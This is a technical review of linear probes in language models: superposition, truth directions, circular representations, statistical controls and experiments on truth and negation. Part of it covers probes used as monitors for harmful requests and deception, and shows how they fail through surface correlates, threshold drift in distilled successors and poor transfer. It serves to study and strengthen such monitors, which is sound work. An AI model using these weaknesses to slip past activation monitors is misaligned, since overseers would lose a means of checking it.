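*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an informal argument for the other layers. A neuron computes a dot product and then applies a nonlinear function. If an earlier layer stores a concept along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step, while other formats would take several. This makes directions a convenient format but doesn't rule out others.

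### Superposition and interference

If each concept has its own direction, a model soon runs out of perpendicular ones, since a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$. But it has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 1/64 for the 4,096 entries of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B. The chance that it is larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that about

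$$e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions can fit with every pair below $\varepsilon$. For $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 28,000 directions if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and about 600 quadrillion if $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

To see whether training would make use of this room, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

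where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W$ are the features' directions. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were zero. When they were rarely zero, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

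The pentagon also shows how superposition can cause a probe to make errors. Each direction has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. A probe along the first direction, with a threshold of 0.5, scores 1 when only the first feature is present. If the first feature is absent and both its neighbours are present, the score is 0.62, a false alarm. If the first feature appears together with one of the two distant ones, the score is 0.19, and the probe misses it. These errors are rare only if few features are active at once.

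Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, analysed this for any number of features. If feature $j$ has strength $z_j$ and direction $a_j$, a probe $b_i$ for feature $i$ gives

$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The sum is the interference. It depends on the angles between the probe and the other features' directions, so two features can have similar directions and still be readable, like gender and language in the earlier example.

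Suppose that at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, each with a strength of at most 1. Keeping every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ then keeps the total interference below $\varepsilon$. By the formula for nearly perpendicular directions, this takes about $4(k/\varepsilon)^2 \ln m$ dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions and linear probes can do much better. The number of dimensions must grow almost with the square of $k$, and adding a threshold or a nonlinear function after the dot product makes little difference. With other nonlinear decoding methods, the number need only grow roughly in proportion to $k$. A model could therefore store every concept along a direction and still have too many active at once for linear probes to read them all. Interference is probably greater in a long, complicated conversation than in the short statements researchers often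 use to train probes.

It is unclear how far this applies to real language models, as Elhage and colleagues say of their own results. Cammarata and others dispute how much superposition real models contain.

### Why a model might keep track of truth

Superposition explains how a model could have room for a truth direction, but not why it would learn one. Language models learn to predict text, much of which is false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text says the moon landing was a hoax, a model that recognises this as false can then predict that the next claim may be that the Earth is flat.

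As a check, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were labelled false. If false events were scattered at random, both events would be false in 0.044% of pairs from the same article. The actual figure was 0.09%. This is only indirect support, because a "false" label means the article describes the event as not having happened, which the article can report truthfully.

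Their toy model learns from sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example is "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell whether the first attribute is correct will predict the second one better. With many possible attributes, the saving is

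$$-\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per example. This is 1 bit if half the examples are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The simplest version has one layer. After it reads subject $x$ and attribute $y$, the layer adds

$$\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y + \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x$$

where $g(x)$ is the correct attribute for $x$, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject for which $y$ would be correct, $e$ and $u$ are the tokens' input and output vectors, and the coefficients are positive. In effect, the layer compares the attribute it remembers with the one it has just read. After "France's capital, Paris" the two match, so the terms partly or completely cancel. After "France's capital, Rome" nothing cancels, and the sum is a longer vector.

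A linear probe can't use this difference in length, because the leftover vectors point in different directions for different facts. But the network then normalises the activation by dividing it by its length. Suppose every activation also has a shared component of size 1 at right angles to the leftover vector. If the leftover vector has length 0 for true statements and 2 for false ones, the shared component after normalisation is 1 for true statements and $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, for false ones, so a threshold between these values separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in the toy model, a direction separates true from false statements with normalisation but not without it. Normalisation also makes the model more confident about the second attribute when the first is correct.

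The theory predicts that a network will memorise facts first and separate true from false later. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this when they trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on data that was 99% true. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but at that point it still predicted a correct second attribute after a wrong first one. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the model became less confident after false statements at roughly the same time. Small models with up to nine layers, trained on simple factual sentences paired by truth, went through the same two phases. Each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment didn't test whether one direction would work for several kinds.

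Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text. The model assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. At layer 11, adding a multiple of the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show how Llama computes truth. The researchers think a real model is unlikely to use exactly the toy mechanism.

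The account also limits what a "truth direction" might mean. In the toy model, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data, so a popular misconception would count as true. Because the two attributes are either both correct or both random, a true statement nearly always comes from a reliable text. We therefore can't use the toy model to predict whether a direction in a real model would track truth or the reliability of the text.

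### Concepts that don't fit on a line

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for representations that need more than one dimension. They excluded those that split into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, and those that split into alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year each arranged in order around a circle.

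Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also appeared to use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is", then replaced the day's position on the circle with a new day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt naming the new day.

A probe with one direction can detect a single day but can't tell all seven apart. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a probe pointing at Monday gives these scores:

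| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday, but Tuesday and Sunday have the same score as each other. A second direction at right angles to the first would distinguish them. Engels and colleagues therefore regard the circle as linear in that it lies in a small flat subspace, and nonlinear in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

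Engels and colleagues also found that "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) retested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found seven separate states instead, one for each day. The time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as much as unrelated phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the time that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a separate early–late direction, outside the plane of the circle, changed it by one to two hours, so the time of day does seem to have its own direction.

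When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation instead moved towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days. A Monday probe would therefore give a lower score when Monday is less certain, and that lower score could be mistaken for a sign of a different day.

Lee and colleagues list other shapes. Numbers in two-digit addition form a spiral in several language models. A probe along the spiral's axis could measure a number's size, but it would miss whatever the turns represent. If one turn covered ten numbers, the probe wouldn't show that 17 and 27 end in the same digit. In GRUs, an older kind of network, a token's position in a sequence forms concentric layers, like those of an onion. A linear probe could fail completely here. If the points for two positions are spread evenly around two concentric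 circles, the difference in means is zero and no straight line separates them, but their distance from the centre does.

A circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it to compute. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented cyclic concepts as circles but did not use the circles for the computation.

### What to expect for a new concept

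These shapes are evidence against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which is that models represent all features along single directions. The weak form is that models represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues point out that hardly any result could refute the weak form, since it allows for concepts without a direction. They propose that researchers specify the model, layer, concept and data for any claim, and whether a probe can only read the concept or the model also uses it.

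A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, linear probes on a model trained on the game Othello were 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The colour of a piece depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and no single direction can combine the two. Someone who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

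Linearity may also depend on frequency in the training data. Lee and colleagues report that the relation between a subject and an object tended to be linear when the two often appeared together, as countries and their capitals do, but not when they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. They also consider it an open question why linear structure is clearest in middle layers, even though the proofs concern the last layer.

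Theory therefore gives some reason to try a linear probe for a concept like deception, but doesn't guarantee that it will work. Training encourages a model to represent whatever helps it predict text, and directions are a convenient way to do so. But the concept may need several directions, as experiments on truth and refusal suggest, or its representation may be curved, or interference may obscure it.

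## Controls that test what a probe's accuracy means

A probe may score well on held-out examples only because it detects something that usually comes with its concept, such as a topic, a length or a style of wording. It may also score well because it has learned the right label for each word.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurate a probe can be when it is trained without any examples of its concept. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained an ordinary probe on the image classifier ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the probe wrongly flagged, such as images without a horse that it classified as horse images, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without the object. On new images, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%, where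 guessing gives 50%. Some of the wrongly flagged images may have shown things that look like the object, as a cow looks like a horse, so the second probes may not have relied only on backgrounds. Still, a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that it has captured a concept if a probe trained without examples of that concept is nearly as accurate.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns during training. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe uses a word's activation to label the word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them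 right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose the word "light" appears four times in the test text, twice as an adjective, once as a noun and once as a verb, and that its control label is "preposition". A probe that memorises one label per word does well on the control task, while a probe that reads only the word's grammatical role does well on the real one:

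| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises one label per word | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | −50 points |
| Reads only the grammatical role | 4 of 4 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 100 points |

Real probes fall between these extremes. Hewitt and Liang trained several on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
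| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was far better at memorising random labels. This is one argument for linear probes, although even the linear probe learned most of the random labels.

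Selectivity also changed which layer looked better. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

Later work disputed the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it has only one control label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. The probing method it describes got 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, although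 other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded for someone who already has the activations, which avoids tuning the probe.

For a probe that scores whole texts instead of words, researchers can adapt the random-label control by shuffling labels among examples that match on a suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. As a control, the study shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. This preserves each position's success rate, so a probe that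 detects only position should do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. The probes' AUROC was higher on the real labels, by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. To test whether a truth probe tracks length, researchers could similarly shuffle the labels among statements of equal length.

### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is the direction of a linear probe trained to separate examples of a concept, such as photos of striped things, from random examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used such vectors to test whether an image classifier's output is sensitive to a concept. If $F_k(h)$ is the classifier's score for class $k$, such as "zebra", given the activation $h$ at some layer, then its sensitivity to a concept with vector $v$ is the directional derivative

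$$S_k(h) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{F_k(h + \varepsilon v) - F_k(h)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla F_k(h) \cdot v$$

The sensitivity is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves towards "striped". Suppose the "striped" direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the gradient $\nabla F_k$ is $(2, -1)$ for one zebra photo, the sensitivity is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If the gradient is $(1, -2)$ for another photo, the sensitivity is $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$, so the same move lowers the score. The concept's TCAV score is the share of photos in the class with a positive sensitivity, which is 0.5 for these two. It ignores how large each sensitivity is.

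Any set of images, even a random one, will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. At one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors.

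Kim and colleagues also tried the method on networks whose behaviour they could check. They printed captions on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks with different rates of wrong captions. Then they removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the picture concept scored higher than the caption concept. For cucumbers, the picture concept's score and the networks' accuracy without captions both rose with the rate of wrong captions.

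The significance test can't detect a flaw that all the concept images share. If every striped photo contains grass, the vector can encode grass in all 500 runs. Nicolson and colleagues add that a vector labelled "striped" may also encode "red", and that its meaning can depend heavily on the images chosen as negatives. They recommend comparing vectors for related concepts and testing several layers. The derivative also measures only the effect of tiny changes to an activation, so it is weaker evidence that a network uses a concept than the larger interventions covered later.

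### Classifiers that use only the text

To test whether a language model probe relies on wording, researchers can train a second classifier on the text alone. A common baseline is a logistic regression on word counts, with rarer words given more weight. If the probe beats this baseline, the model has probably computed something from the text that the word counts miss. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats only a probe's margin over its strongest baseline as evidence of information inside the model.

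That margin depends on the concept. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for a text-only classifier and 0.97 for one that used activations, since word counts mishandle phrases like "not bad". In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a text-only classifier distinguished ten emotions with 54.6% accuracy. A probe on the embeddings, before any layer had run, reached 54.5%, and a probe at layer 11 reached 63.6%. The margin was smallest for sycophancy. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the AUROCs of text-only classifiers and probes differed by 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma-3-12B and by 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B.

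A text-only baseline needs enough training data to be a fair comparison. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the baseline's AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for harmful requests were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but classifiers based on word counts usually exceeded 95%. The datasets were therefore too easy to show whether the probes relied on the same words, since two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways.

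### Harmful requests and successor models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is labelled safe, and "How can I kill a person?" unsafe. Tsatsos tested the probes on types of prompt left out of training. On four base models, which are not yet tuned for chat, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

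Much of that advantage disappeared on 655 toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, and 1,319 that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation had judged safe. The probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the text-only classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, the margin was only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also 29% to 42% of the safe ones, so they seem to respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

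The probes scored much higher with easier harmless examples. When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, the AUROCs were 0.944 to 0.998. Testing only against these instructions could have made the probes seem nearly perfect.

Tsatsos also applied each probe, without retraining, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat version and a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written with its R1 model. In these successors, the safety direction (the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts) had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

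A simple model shows why a rotation of this size need not do much damage. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and their means are $s$ spreads apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to $s = 1.81$. If the two classes are round clouds, rotating the line between their means by 35 degrees away from the probe multiplies $s$ by $\cos 35° = 0.82$, which lowers the AUROC to about 0.85. The actual losses were smaller. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes achieved, more than the angles predicted, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore. The successors' safe and unsafe prompts were also slightly easier to separate.

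Tsatsos made 38 other directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated these about as much as it rotated the safety direction, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

The ranking of prompts carried over better than the thresholds. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

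### Test data that break the correlation

Researchers can directly test whether a probe relies on a correlate of the concept by finding or writing examples that have one without the other. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probes classified only 8% to 37% of the results as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This suggests that the probes were relying on phrasing typical of the harmful datasets. However, GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that resembled the original words, which can produce odd text, and rephrasing may have removed that oddness as well as the typical phrasing.

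The probes also did poorly on new datasets. After training on one collection of harmful prompts, they caught at most 30.5% of those in another, HarmBench. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly, each identified at least 96.5% of the HarmBench prompts as unsafe, so the models could make a distinction that the probes had not learned. This was partly because of the training data, in which the harmless examples were ordinary instructions and phrasing did predict the label. Tsatsos's results on XSTest suggest that better-matched examples help but don't solve the problem.

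A third group of examples can help measure how much a correlate contributes to a probe's accuracy. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) probed four Polish language models for familiarity with names. Probes separated 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones with AUROCs of 0.990 to 1.000, but they might have been detecting unusual strings. The number of tokens in a name alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.681. Brzezinka therefore added 42 real but obscure athletes. Probes separated famous from obscure names with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000, which shows that the result doesn't depend on invented strings. They also separated obscure from invented names, with AUROCs of 0.819 to 0.913, although the models should have been unfamiliar with both. The form of a name therefore probably contributes to the original result, unless the models were partly familiar with the obscure names.

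### Permutation tests for the best layer

A permutation test measures how much of the best layer's score could be luck. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layer, and records the score. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

Vicidomini ran 200 shuffles for the truth direction with an AUROC of 0.938. None reached that score, so $p = 1/201 \approx 0.005$, the lowest value that 200 shuffles can give.

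With few examples, a probe can score well by chance. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of the famous and invented athletes, the best layer's AUROC averaged around 0.65, and 5% of shuffles scored above a threshold of 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. An AUROC of 0.70 would therefore have been weak evidence of a concept direction in that experiment. The shuffled scores were high partly because Brzezinka counted a reversed direction as a success, so no score could fall below 0.5.

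Each shuffle should apply to all layers at once, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) specifies for a related comparison between models. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their probes tend to score well by chance on the same shuffles. Shuffling each layer separately would remove this correlation and overestimate the accuracy that the best layer could reach by chance.

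When Brzezinka instead chose the layer on half of the names and scored it on the other half, the probes' average AUROCs were still 0.977 to 0.993. Choosing the layer on the test data can matter much more than it did here. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks for brain recordings, it raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. But in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), stricter selection changed the results by at most 0.010.

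A permutation test checks only whether a probe's accuracy could be due to chance. If true statements are longer than false ones, shuffling the labels also breaks the link between length and truth, so a probe that detects only length will pass.

### An order for the checks

These checks assume that the labels are correct, which is itself in dispute for deception. The cheapest come first:

1. **Keep related examples together and choose the layer without the test data.** This rules out scores inflated by shared topics or by picking the luckiest layer.
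2. **Repeat the whole analysis with shuffled labels.** If the real score is far above the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.
3. **Train the same kind of probe on a control task.** High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe is just memorising words. Shuffling labels within groups that share a position or length tests whether the probe relies only on that property.
4. **Train a strong classifier on the text alone.** A clear margin over it rules out the explanation that word counts could do the same job on this dataset.
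5. **Test on examples that separate the concept from its likely correlates, preferably from another source.** Success rules out complete dependence on the correlates that the new examples break, but not on others.
6. **Set the threshold again on data like those the probe will meet, including harmless cases that look suspicious.** This guards against a good AUROC hiding an unusable rate of false alarms.
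7. **Change the activations along the direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.** The other checks can't rule out that the model ignores the information.

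## Readout experiments on true and false statements

Researchers have tested probes for truth more thoroughly than probes for any other concept. Simple factual statements are cheap to label, and it is easy to change their topic, grammar or context and see whether a probe still works. But a probe that classifies such statements well could be tracking at least four things:

- what is true
- what the model believes, meaning the answer it has learned or can work out, even if that answer is wrong
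- what people commonly say
- what the current speaker would say, where the speaker may be a character that the model is playing

All four give the same answer for "Paris is in France", but they differ for popular misconceptions, facts the model has learned wrongly, and conversations in which the model plays someone with unusual views.

### Transfer to new topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected language models to track truth because this helps predict what comes next, as Ravfogel and colleagues also argue. They collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made false statements by giving one item another item's property, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probe was a small neural network, not a single direction.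 They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning patterns specific to the test topic.

Averaged over the six topics, the probe's accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. The same kind of probe reached only 54% on BERT, an older model. OPT also scored 54% when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly whether statements were true. The gap between this score and the probe's 71% suggests that OPT's activations contained more information about truth than its answers did. But 54% is barely better than guessing, so the gap partly reflects how badly OPT handled the question format.

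Azaria and Mitchell then had OPT write its own sentences, and three people checked 245 of them. The probe's accuracy on these was at most 64%. It classified about 70% of the sentences as true, although fewer than half were. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value chosen using a separate 30% of the sentences, increased accuracy to 71%. Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show that OPT was lying when it wrote a false sentence, since it may have been mistaken.

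Marks and Tegmark tested whether a single direction could separate true from false statements across topics with almost nothing in common. They used three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words, a result that shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain.

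A probe could still separate true statements from false ones by detecting how probable the text is. Negated statements help rule this out. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it would make the statement false. The correlation between truth and the probability of the text was 0.95 for affirmative statements about Spanish words, but −0.89 for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark trained another set of probes to tell likely from unlikely final words in texts that weren't factual statements. These probes did well on the affirmative statements about Spanish words, but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. The models' activations therefore contain information about truth beyond how probable the text is.

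Marks and Tegmark also shifted activations along the truth directions they had found, which changed whether the models labelled a statement true or false. But they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot distinguish truth from what people widely believe.

### The negation problem

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the accuracies at layer 52 of 60:

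| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

For the last column, the training data also included negated statements about the other topic and the affirmative versions of the test statements. Accuracy was still only about 60%.

Scores below 50% on negated statements mean that the probes were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing. This would happen if a probe detected whether "earth" and "sun" belong together, because inserting "not" reverses a statement's truth without changing that association. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that merely correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

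In a reply to this problem, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. One component of the activation depends only on whether a statement is true. The other also depends on its polarity, that is, on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. The idea can be written as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ works the same way for both kinds of sentence, while the effect along $t_P$ reverses when the sentence is negated.

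For example, suppose that $\mu$ is zero, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements then points along (1, 2), and one trained on both kinds points along (1, 0):

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Berlin is the capital of France (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
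| Berlin is not the capital of France (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative-only probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the errors on negated statements occur whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier based on this account, and it was 94% accurate on simple statements.

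Vicidomini found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using four versions of each fact like those in the table. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The truth directions for the two kinds of statement had a cosine similarity of −0.415, so they were partly opposed. Adding them cancels the part that depends on polarity, which is why Vicidomini's general direction worked on negated statements.

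Poulis and colleagues showed that the balance between the two components changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, which would explain why the reversal on negated statements disappeared there. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two dimensions as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in their 13-billion-parameter model. The directions separating true from false were opposite for statements about cities and their negations in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally the same.

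### Do only capable models have a truth direction?

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (June 2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis and attributes the failure on negation to the models, not the probes. The study trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. A probe counted as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5.

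| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made almost no difference for the more capable models. The study also included a control to check that the probes weren't creating the structure themselves. On affirmative statements about animals, all four probes had an AUROC of 1.0 when trained on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when trained on a copy with random weights.

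The study's test doesn't quite establish its conclusion that not all language models have a consistent truth direction. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even when a general truth direction exists, as the Berlin example shows. Vicidomini found such a direction in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters by using both kinds of statement. The choice of layer could also explain some of the failures. For Llama-3.1-8B, the study used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the general and polarity-dependent components about equally strong in the chat version of the model. A safer conclusion is that, at the layers tested, the general component is stronger relative to the polarity-dependent one in more capable models. An AUROC just above 0.5 shows that a probe isn't reversed, but doesn't show that it would be useful.

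Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons also suggest that the truth direction becomes more general in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. This would happen if the model mainly represented whether the first number was larger, which makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction.

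### Statements with no known answer

A probe with one direction and one threshold has to classify every statement as true or false, including statements about things the model has no information about. For *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled them "neither". They added true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, bringing the total to over 22,000, and tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

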